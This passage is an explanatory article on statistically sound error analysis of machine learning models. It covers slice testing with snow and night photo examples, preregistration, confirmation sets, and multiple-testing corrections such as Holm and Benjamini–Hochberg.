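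After finding one failure, an analyst naturally looks for similar examples and soon has many, but their number mostly reflects how hard the analyst searched. Counter-examples are easier to interpret. An analyst who suspects that snow causes the failures can look for snow photos that the model got right, and for photos without snow that resemble the failures in other ways, such as pale walls or fog. If the model also fails on pale walls, the problem may be low contrast. But an analyst who looks for counter-examples will also find some for nearly any true claim, since a model that fails on 40% of snow photos still gets 60% of them right.

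### Twelve night photos among twenty errors

Reading only errors is probably the most tempting of these methods. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test photos were taken at night, and the model gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong. An analyst reads 20 of the errors, picked at random, finds that 12 are night photos, and concludes that the model struggles at night. But a model that failed equally often by day and by night would produce the same result on average, because 60% of its errors would be night photos.

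The error rate at night is the share of errors that are night photos, times the overall error rate, divided by the share of *all* photos that are night photos. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 20%, the same as the overall rate. If only 30% of all photos were night photos, the same 12 night photos among 20 errors would imply an error rate of 40% at night and about 11% by day. The analyst can't tell from the 20 errors which case is real.

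Twenty errors are also too few to show that night makes no difference. Allowing for chance, the true share of night photos among all the errors could be from about 39% to 81%, which corresponds to an error rate at night between 13% and 27%.

The count of 12 in 20 is still useful for estimating how much a fix could help. Ng has teams read about 100 errors and tally the kinds they find for this purpose. If a cat recogniser is 90% accurate and 5% of its errors are photos of dogs, a perfect fix for dogs would raise its accuracy only to 90.5%. If half of its errors are dogs, the fix could raise it to 95%. A perfect fix for night photos would likewise remove about 60% of the errors in the example. The model is no worse at night, but a team can reasonably work on night photos because there are so many of them.

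To find out whether the model is worse at night, the analyst has to know how common night photos are. If the photos carry timestamps, a script can count the night ones. Otherwise the analyst can also read some of the 800 photos that the model got right. Suppose they read 20 and find that 12 are night photos too. Night photos are then equally common among successes and failures, so there is no sign that the model is worse at night.

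Pooling the 40 photos gives the right rates only if the analyst weights them, because the sample includes a far larger share of the errors than of the correct photos. Each error had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and so counts as 10 errors, while each correct photo had a 1 in 40 chance and counts as 40.

| | Errors | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night photos, as read | 12 | 12 | 50% |
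| Day photos, as read | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Night photos, weighted | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Day photos, weighted | 80 | 320 | 20% |

This repair works for any sampling scheme in which every example had a known, nonzero chance of selection. It fails when the sample contains only errors, because the correctly classified photos had no chance of selection and weighting can't make up for their absence. It also fails when an analyst picks whatever looks interesting, because the chances of selection are unknown, which is why it helps to record them at the start.

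Rechecking only the labels of misclassified examples can also bias a test score. Ng considers a classifier that is 98% accurate on 1,000 examples. Rechecking the labels of its 20 errors is much easier than rechecking those of its 980 successes, so people often check only the errors. Each label they correct in the model's favour raises its score, but examples where both the model and the label are wrong still count as successes. Ng finds this acceptable for building a product but not for a research paper that needs an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

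### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Selective reading has misled people who study the insides of language models. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers often find the inputs that give it the highest numbers and look for a theme. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the simplest method available.

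In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. These were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had read only the Quora sentences would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responded to questions about the meaning of songs.

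The researchers then had annotators examine sets of ten sentences from four datasets. For 80% of the neurons, both annotators saw a pattern in the ten sentences that activated the neuron most. The figure was about the same (82%) for random mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own. The individual neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at any extreme tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers its own small region of the language, so the extremes differ between datasets.

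Some of the patterns came from the annotators. As a control, the researchers mixed in 29 sets of ten random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in four of these sets, and only one did in another 11, so at least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half. A few of these patterns may have been real, since a dataset can lean towards certain topics. But one annotator reported almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

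Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some patterns that held across datasets. They counted the pairs of words and neurons in which the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed this trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

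According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the illusion also arose because people looked only at the strongest activations. These show whether the inputs that excite a neuron fit a description, but not whether other inputs that fit the description excite it too. If neuron 221 doesn't respond to most questions about songs, the top ten sentences won't show this. Johnson and colleagues' volunteers had the same problem with giraffes among trees. A second dataset wouldn't necessarily solve it, because its top ten would also leave out the failures.

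Checking a description against every input would be more thorough, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that this would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron in an image model. A uniform sample costs less, but for a rare concept like "lizard" it may contain no examples. So they use a cheap image-recognition model to guess which images contain the concept, and people label more of the images that matter most for the estimate. Every image has at least a tiny chance of being selected, and they weight each label according to that chance, as in the night example. They reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels that uniform sampling needed.

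Other researchers have moved towards deliberate tests. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds new inputs from the suspected concept and observes whether the neuron responds. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour on data unlike the data that suggested it, particularly where a misleading shortcut no longer works. A confirmation set drawn from the same source would not meet this standard. Unread Quora questions might well have supported the theory about songs for Quora questions, but they could not have shown that it held for BERT in general.

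### How much to read when the model writes text

People who build applications on language models now often hear that they should read more of the outputs. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who publish a guide to evaluating such applications, call reading and categorising failures the most important activity in evaluation. In Husain's *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), a slide headed "Looking At The Data" is followed by one that adds, "Really. Do It." Other people learn from the start that they must never look at the test data. Both are sound advice, but they apply to different data.

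Husain and Shankar's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) recommends starting with about 100 varied *traces*, which are complete records of user sessions. It advises having a person annotate at least the first 30 without help from an AI system, whose early guesses could bias their judgment. It also recommends continuing past 100 while new traces reveal new kinds of failure. This rule is good for deciding when reading has stopped being productive, but it doesn't establish that the list of failures is complete, because 100 random examples can easily miss a failure that affects 1% of sessions.

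Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, start with exploratory ways of choosing traces and move to targeted ones. A team can begin with random traces, then take examples from clusters of similar traces, look at extremes such as very long sessions, and use complaints or automatic flags. Each targeted method misses some problems. For instance, users don't report every problem, and automatic flags are more likely to catch problems that their makers already knew about. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random traces in every batch. The team can also use these random traces to estimate how common a failure is. To do that with the other traces, it would need to know how likely each one was to be selected.

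If reading random examples turns up few problems, Husain and Shankar (2025, *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*) suggest writing queries that deliberately test whether the model follows its instructions. These queries can prove that a failure is possible, but their failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails for ordinary users.

The people who urge everyone to read examples also set some aside. Many teams use a second language model as a judge to grade outputs, and they adjust its instructions until its grades agree with a person's. Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert label 100 to 200 outputs for each kind of failure. They suggest using 10% to 20% of these as examples in the judge's instructions, 40% to 45% to refine the judge, and the remaining 40% to 45% as a small lock box for one final test. If the lock box contains 40 failures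 and the judge catches 36, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two decent ones.

Both rules are easy to follow when an application has a steady stream of users. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review, typically every two to four weeks. A team can read this month's traces freely because it can test its suspicions on new ones next month.

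In a fixed benchmark of 500 tasks, every task the analyst reads to form a claim leaves one fewer for checking it. But a rule against ever reading the rest would also keep faulty tasks from being found. Nobody would have found the SWE-bench Verified test that required an unmentioned function name by looking at scores. Leaving data unread does not make them representative or correctly labelled. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which compares errors in psychology and machine learning, lists the split between training and test data among the procedures that researchers trust too much.

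A reasonable compromise is to let someone who makes no claims about the model check the grading of the confirmation set. That person should see a random selection of tasks, without the model's answers, so that they can't look harder at the failures. The analyst should not read the set until they have written down their claims and tested them on it. They can then add it to the exploration set and study it as closely as they like, as long as they test whatever they find there on other data.

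## Testing a suspected pattern on new examples

Suppose an analyst reading an exploration set notices that the model got 8 of 20 snow photos (40%) wrong, compared with 20% of all photos, and suspects that it is weak on snow. The analyst has several decisions to make before testing this on unread photos.

### Turning a suspicion into a claim

The claim "the model struggles with snow" doesn't specify whether a photo of a dog indoors, with snow visible through the window, counts as a snow photo. If the analyst decides such cases after seeing the model's answers, they will tend to put failures in the snow group. The claim therefore needs a *membership rule* for deciding, without using the model's output, whether an example belongs in the group.

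Johnson and colleagues wrote rules of this kind to check their participants' descriptions. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photo had to show at least one person, and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth. The researchers kept each rule consistent with the images the participant had ticked. They applied the rules without knowing the model's error rate on the photos they selected.

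Without a rule, people can mean different things by the same words. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension models to reproduce the error categories of a published analysis. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selects roughly the right words from a passage but starts or stops in the wrong place. One participant's definition allowed answers to be up to two words off at each end and covered 22.1% of the model's errors. Another's required a high overlap with the right answer and covered 13.8%. The share ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% across all participants, yet on average they rated the accuracy of their versions at 4.8 out of 5.

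The remaining decisions are easier to see in a complete plan.

| Decision | Plan for the snow claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model errs more often on snow photos than on other photos that users upload |
| Membership rule | Snow covers at least a quarter of the visible ground, as judged by someone who can't see the model's answers |
| Comparison group | Photos from the same uploads that don't meet the rule |
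| Smallest gap that matters | 10 percentage points |
| Sample | 100 photos of each kind, chosen at random |
| Test | Two-proportion test, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Report | The gap and its 95% interval, whatever the result |

Apart from snow, the comparison group should differ from the slice as little as possible. If the snow photos came from phones and the others from a professional photo library, the test would partly compare phones with professional cameras.

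Choosing the smallest gap that matters is a practical judgment. A two-point gap may be too small to matter in an app that sorts holiday photos, but not in a car that has to recognise stop signs.

### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means recording the plan before the analysis, which makes it harder to change the plan unnoticed. Researchers often do this on a website such as OSF or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain that readers can then see which parts of an analysis the researchers planned and which they added later. Readers can also find planned tests whose results were never reported. Researchers can still make choices after seeing the data, but preregistration discourages this by making those choices visible.

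Such choices can greatly change a result. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because few messages get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

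Hofman and colleagues propose registering an analysis plan twice, once before training a model and again before opening the test set. They interviewed machine learning researchers who tried the procedure on a sample problem, and found that several might have produced biased estimates without it. An analyst testing a suspected pattern can register only at the second point, after reading the exploration set and before opening the confirmation set, because they don't suspect the pattern until they have read the exploration set. In a small team, sending a dated message to whoever keeps the confirmation set would probably give most of the same protection.

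### Thirty errors in 100 snow photos

Suppose that the model gets 30 of the 100 new snow photos wrong and 18 of the 100 others. The gap is 12 points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the two error rates:

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.060, or 6 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.7 points, or about 0 to 24.

The *two-proportion test* takes as its null hypothesis that both groups have the same error rate. The best estimate of that rate is 48 errors in 200 photos, or 24%. If both groups had that rate, the gap between their observed error rates would have a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 × 2/100), or about 6.04 points. The observed gap is 1.99 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.047.

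*Fisher's exact test* gives a higher p-value, 0.068. It treats the total of 48 errors as fixed and calculates, without approximation, how often a random division of them between two groups of 100 would be at least as uneven as 30 and 18. But because errors come in whole numbers, a 5% cut-off gives false alarms less than 5% of the time, and the test misses more real patterns.

The claim passes because the plan named the two-proportion test, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047. Without a plan, the analyst could have chosen that value, the 0.068 from Fisher's exact test or the one-sided 0.023, depending on which conclusion they preferred.

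It is a narrow pass, though, and I would not expect anyone to redesign a model because of it.

 

The plan set 10 points as the smallest gap that matters. The interval includes gaps of one or two points as well as gaps above 20, so these data can't settle whether the true gap is large enough to matter. The analyst could conclude that it is if the whole interval lay above 10, or that any difference is too small to matter if the whole interval lay between −10 and 10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, fixed in advance, to decide when two versions of a model behave similarly enough.

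The gap also shrank, from 20 points in the exploration set to 12. Gaps usually shrink on new data when an analyst picked the slice because it looked bad. Adding the original 20 snow photos to the new 100 would lower the p-value to 0.02, but that would count the photos that prompted the suspicion as evidence for it.

The sample was too small for a gap of this size. For two error rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of photos per group that gives 80% power is

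(1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 30% and 18%, this comes to 198 (Fisher's test needs about 215). The next table gives other cases, assuming an error rate of 18% on photos without snow.

| True error rate on snow | Power with 100 photos per group | Photos per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 89% | 80 |
| 30% | 51% | 200 |
| 28% | 39% | 280 |
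| 24% | 18% | 720 |

A sample of 100 per group would have been enough if the gap had been 20 points, as the first photos suggested. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that matters, which here means about 280 per group.

If snow photos are scarce, the analyst can add more photos without snow. With 100 snow photos and 1,000 without snow, the power to detect a 12-point gap rises from 51% to about 80%.

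The analyst shouldn't keep adding photos until the result becomes significant. Testing at 100 photos per group, and again at 200 if the first result isn't significant, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%.

Suppose the model had instead got 22 snow photos wrong. The gap would be 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 15, so the test would neither confirm the claim nor rule out a 10-point weakness. The analyst should still report this result. Otherwise a colleague may notice the same 20 photos and repeat the work. Readers also need to know how many claims the analyst tested to judge how far to trust the ones that passed.

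### Which test fits which question

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What is the error rate on snow, and is it above a fixed limit? | Binomial interval, such as Wilson's |
| Is the error rate higher on snow than on other photos? | Two-proportion test, or Fisher's exact test when counts are small |
| Does a new model do better than the old one on the same snow photos? | McNemar's test |
| Any of these, when examples share a source or a prompt is repeated | Clustered standard errors, or resampling of whole groups |

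A *binomial interval* gives the plausible range for a single error rate. The usual formula is unreliable on small samples. If a model makes no errors on 20 beach photos, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the model could still fail on other beach photos. The *Wilson interval* contains every error rate consistent with the observed count, which here means 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real evaluation results and chose the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores.

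For the 30 errors in 100 snow photos, the Wilson interval is 22% to 40%. If a customer had required an error rate of at most 20% on snow, that interval would be enough to show, without a comparison group, that the model probably fails the requirement.

*McNemar's test* compares two models on the same examples. Suppose a team retrains its model, and errors on the 100 snow photos fall from 30 to 20. The test ignores photos that both models get right or both get wrong, because they don't help show which model is better. If the new model fixed 14 of the old errors and made 4 new ones, the p-value is the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, which is 0.03. Treating the results as two separate groups of 100 photos gives 0.10, because it ignores that both models got many of the same photos wrong. Miller calls the extra precision from pairing "free", and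 calculates that it cuts the variance by a third in a simple case where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

All these tests assume independent examples. Suppose each group of 100 photos came from 20 cameras, five from each, and errors on photos from the same camera had a correlation of 0.25. The standard error of the gap would then be about 1.4 times as large, and the interval of 0 to 24 points would widen to −5 to 29, so the claim would no longer pass. *Clustered standard errors* make this correction by measuring how strongly errors are correlated within a cluster, such as the photos from one camera. Another method is to repeatedly resample whole clusters at random and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites a finding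 by Messing (2026) that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but running 20 prompts five times each still tests only 20 prompts, even though it produces 100 answers. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and treating each average as one observation. Repeats reduce the variance, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each prompt twice cuts the variance by a third, six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

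Miller advises against turning off the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, unless the analyst wants to study the model at that setting. In a true-or-false version of the example, the model's answer to each prompt is then either always right or always wrong. The score is as noisy as it was when the model answered each prompt once at the normal setting, and repeating the prompts no longer reduces the noise.

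Software now handles most of these calculations. *evalci* covers paired and clustered comparisons, and every method in it is decades old.

### Tools that include a check

Several research tools let people test a suspicion while they explore. They differ mainly in whether the test uses new examples.

Errudite, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, makes users write their description of a suspected pattern as a query, then runs it on every example in the dataset, including those the model got right. Four of the ten participants in its user study suspected that the model was easily distracted. For example, when a question asked for a person, it would name the wrong person from the passage. A query found 192 errors of this kind, 5.7% of the total, but the model was barely less accurate when such distractors were present. It was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was a name, date or similar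 item, and on 79% of those where the passage also contained other items of the same type. Participants who had believed in the weakness dropped or revised the claim after making similar queries.

Wu and colleagues also report 88% accuracy on the passages where the model chose the right type of item. That figure is not a fair comparison, because the model's own answers determine which passages are included.

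Participants reported an average of 2.1 findings each and rated their confidence in them at 4.0 out of 5. The study did not check the findings on other data, so it shows that the tool can overturn a belief but not how often the remaining beliefs are true.

iSEA, a tool for text classifiers by Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, proposes the patterns itself. It searches for words, or combinations of words and features such as document length, that go with a high error rate. It shows rules like "contains *island*" with a p-value or a 95% interval, and users can edit them or write their own. However, it calculates these statistics on the same test set that it searched. They have the same defect as the p-value for the worst of 50 photo groups, and the search can begin with hundreds of words. Yuan and colleagues evaluated iSEA with two invented scenarios and interviews with three experts,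 which couldn't show whether its rules hold up.

In one of the scenarios, a product manager compares tweets containing female and male pronouns and concludes that the difference in error rates is not significant because the two 95% intervals overlap. This is a common mistake, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The Wilson intervals for snow photos (22% to 40%) and other photos (12% to 27%) overlap, for example, but the two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.047. The manager needed an interval for the difference.

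Deblinder, a tool presented in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021), helps developers test a suspected pattern on new examples. The researchers paid online workers to explain why they thought a model that detects glasses had failed on particular photos. Developers use Deblinder to group similar explanations into a claim, such as "it misses glasses with clear frames". They then search the photo site Flickr for more examples and mark whether the model gets each one right, while a bar shows the running accuracy. Seeing the running accuracy makes it easy to stop searching as soon as the results seem to support the claim.

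Ten practitioners tried Deblinder, and seven suspected that the model had trouble with glasses that had thin, clear or missing rims. This agreement suggests that the workers' explanations led people to the same suspicion, but not that the suspicion was correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the model with 673 extra photos, chosen to include clear glasses and covered faces. At almost every training-set size, it improved more than a model retrained with 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses. This is good evidence that the suspicions were useful, although the experiment can't show which of them was correct.

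AdaVision has the most convincing evaluation of the four. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes how it searches five billion web images for a topic the user types in, such as "stop sign". The user marks results as passes, failures or off-topic, and the next search favours images similar to the failures. In a study with 40 people, users found nearly twice as many failures this way as with an ordinary search. Some discovered that a commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

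A search aimed at failures can't measure how common they are. In the study, a topic counted as a bug once the user had found 8 or 10 failures in it, regardless of how many successes they also found. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on 30 topics from AdaVision sessions. For each topic, they searched using only its name, skipped images that users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic.

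| Source of the topics | Average failure rate on new images |
|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.5% |
| Domino, with automatic captions (two versions) | 8.6% and 7.3% |
| Plain descriptions, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% |

The plain descriptions are a good comparison group because the researchers found those images in the same way. On average, the AdaVision topics clearly describe weaknesses, though some of the 30 may not. Domino did much better in Johnson and colleagues' study, but people wrote the descriptions in that study, and the model was weaker and had more errors to find.

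### What a confirmed pattern leaves open

Searching for matching images can distort the result. Johnson and colleagues' model detected broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photos in the test set, but in 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". They suspect that CLIP ranks photos higher when the object is in plain view, which also makes them easier for the model. If the model detected broccoli in 60% of the "broccoli on pizza" photos that CLIP found, it would show no weakness there compared with all the broccoli photos, but a gap of 28 points compared with CLIP's top 100.

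Johnson and colleagues used the second comparison so that the same bias would affect both groups. This probably helps, but the bias may not be equally strong in both. They also tried searching for photos that matched the description better than they matched the plain object name. For five test descriptions, the model was right on 47% of the photos from the ordinary search and 30% of those from the new one. All of these photos matched the descriptions, so the difference came from the search method. Labelling a random sample avoids the problem but takes more work.

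A pass also applies only to the population the new examples came from. Gao and colleagues partly tested whether their patterns hold elsewhere by collecting images for the same 30 topics from Google Images. The model was right on 76.7% of them, compared with 72.6% of the images from the original collection, so most of the weakness carried over. But both sets of images came from the web, so the result might not extend to photos from a car's camera.

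Confirming a pattern also doesn't identify its cause. The model may fail on snow photos because they have low contrast. One way to investigate is to change only the suspected cause and run the model again. For example, Deblinder users can darken the frames of a pair of clear glasses in a photo. Wu and colleagues took the 192 passages where the model had chosen a distracting item and replaced that item with a meaningless symbol. The model then gave the right answer in 48% of them, chose the symbol in 23%, and gave another wrong answer in 29%. So distracting items caused many of these errors, even though the model was hardly less accurate on passages that contained them.

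Some of Wu and colleagues' participants worried that edits could have side effects. An altered photo or passage may confuse a model in ways that a natural one would not, so natural counter-examples, such as photos of fog without snow, are a useful second check. If the model fails on those too, adding only snow photos to the training data may not fix the fog errors.

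## Allowing for the number of patterns examined

Inspecting the exploration set usually gives an analyst more than one suspicion. Suppose the analyst has ten, about things such as snow, night, beaches and blurred photos, writes them down, and tests each on the confirmation set. The p-values, from smallest to largest, are: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.045, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.85.

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the model had none of the ten weaknesses and the tests were independent, at least one test would come out significant 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). The analyst therefore needs a stricter threshold, and how strict it should be depends on which mistakes the analyst most needs to avoid.

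### Two ways of counting mistakes

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false pattern in a group, or "family", of tests. If an analyst reports R patterns and V of them are false, the family-wise error rate is P(V ≥ 1). The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, counting V/R as zero when the analyst reports nothing.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argued that researchers need to control the family-wise rate only when a single false finding would spoil the overall conclusion. That applies if a customer will reject the model over any confirmed weakness. A false finding matters less to a team deciding which photos to collect for training, because if one collection in 20 is wasted, the other 19 are still useful.

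If the model has no weak slices, the two rates are equal, because every pattern the analyst reports is false. If it has some, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so limiting that rate instead lets the analyst report more patterns.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many audits. In any one audit that lists four patterns, none or all of them might be false. The rate also applies only to the full list. If an analyst finds 20 patterns this way and publishes only the three most surprising, the average share of false patterns among those three may be higher than 5%.

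### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests at the 5% level, the analyst reports only patterns with a p-value of 0.005 or less.

*Holm's* method, which Holm (1979) introduced in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxes the limit step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
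2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one above its limit, and report only those before it.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the smallest a limit of 0.05 × 1/10, the next 0.05 × 2/10, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its limit, and report it along with all the smaller ones.

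| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All three |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | All three |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | None |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | None |
| 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.05 | None |

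So six patterns pass without a correction, two with Bonferroni or Holm, and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. With Benjamini–Hochberg, a pattern can pass even if its p-value is above its own limit. If the third p-value had been 0.017 instead of 0.012, it would have been above its limit of 0.015, but the third pattern would still have passed because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never reports fewer patterns. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it "uniformly better". But the gain is often small. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) tested computer models separately on different parts of their input range. Without a correction, the family-wise error rate was 8.7% to 24.2%, depending on the number of parts. Bonferroni reduced it to about 4% to 6%, and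 switching to Holm raised the chance of detecting a real fault by at most one percentage point.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work however the tests are related. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which the tests tend to be wrong together. Overlapping slices, such as snow and winter, often have this dependence, but slices that exclude each other, such as cats and dogs, may not, because an error on a cat photo can't also be an error on a dog photo.

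According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, a stricter version called Benjamini–Yekutieli controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests, and so does a version that uses e-values, another measure of evidence. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. It would report only one of the ten patterns here, fewer than Bonferroni. Any method that controls the family-wise rate also controls the false discovery rate, so an analyst with few tests and doubts about dependence may do better with Holm.

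With any of these methods, the analyst has to choose which tests belong to the family. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, in which the reported death rate was substantially lower with one of them. The p-value for that difference was 0.0095, one of 15 p-values for events after treatment. With those 15 as the family, three results were significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg, with the difference in deaths significant only under the latter. The trial had 40 comparisons in all, including those on arteries and on the patients' initial condition. With all 40 in one family, only two of the 15 would have been significant under Bonferroni. For an analyst with a confirmation set, the natural family is every claim tested on it.

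Correcting for more tests requires more data, but the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Detecting an error rate of 30% on snow against 18% elsewhere takes 200 photos per group if snow is the only claim tested. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 340 if snow is one of ten claims and about 610 if it is one of 1,000.

Even after correction, the gaps measured for patterns that pass tend to be too large, as with the first 20 snow photos. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* calls this the "winner's curse".

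### Comparisons nobody counted

All three corrections require the number of tests. A written list of claims gives that number for the confirmation set. Nobody knows the number for the exploration set, because a glance that finds nothing also counts as a comparison, and people rarely record those glances.

Leaving out patterns that were examined but looked ordinary can change which patterns pass a correction. Suppose the ten p-values came from the exploration set, and the analyst had also glanced at 40 other slices, all with p-values above 0.05. With all 50 tests counted, each of the three corrections would pass only one pattern.

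The number of patterns to allow for can be large even if the analyst looked at just one slice. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing" (running many tests and reporting the best) from running one test that would have been different if the data had been different. They think the second is much more common. Researchers accused of it tend to reply, truthfully, that they did only one analysis.

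Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans score differently on a maths test when the problems are about health care rather than the military. The researcher can explain the expected pattern appearing only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would support the theory, as would several others, so the chance of finding some support in pure noise is well above 5%.

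An analyst who tests for an effect of snow after seeing failures in snow is in the same position. The false-alarm rate depends on all the tests the analyst might have run, which no one can list.

Decisions about which data to use can also depend on what the data show. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that linked men's arm circumference and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. The result was not significant in the American sample until the researchers dropped two survey questions that they considered unreliable there. That may have been sensible, but they decided it after seeing the data. Someone who removes "mislabelled" photos from a slice after seeing the model's errors has the same problem.

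Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths matter less when samples are large and the real differences are big. If a model fails on 300 of 500 snow photos and 20% of all other photos, no plausible number of hidden comparisons would explain the difference.

*Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) proposes correcting for comparisons as they occur. The analyst corrects for the patterns tested in each chart, then multiplies the p-values by 2 for the first chart, 4 for the second, 8 for the third, and so on. This limits the family-wise error rate however many charts there are, but by the tenth chart the multiplier is 1,024. The analyst must also define the patterns before viewing the data used to test them. Knowledge of the subject helps, because an analyst who asks three well-chosen questions has fewer comparisons to correct for than one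 who tries everything.

### Shuffling the errors and repeating the search

If a computer did the searching, the analyst doesn't need to count comparisons. They can run the same search on data with no patterns and see how bad the worst slice looks by chance. This is a *permutation test*:

1. Fix the search, including which slices it covers, how small a slice may be and how it scores them.
2. Run it on the real results and record the worst slice's score.
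3. Shuffle the "right" and "wrong" marks among the photos, leaving the photos and their tags unchanged. The model now has the same number of errors, but they are unrelated to what the photos show.
4. Run the whole search again and record the worst slice's score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Count the shuffles whose worst slice scored at least as badly as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide. The result is the p-value.

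In the earlier example of 1,000 photos in 50 groups of 20, the worst group had eight errors. About 79% of shuffles would produce a group with at least eight errors, so the p-value is roughly 0.8, compared with 0.03 for snow tested alone. If the worst group had ten errors, the p-value would be about 0.11, and with eleven it would be about 0.02. The procedure only shuffles existing answers, so the model doesn't have to be run again.

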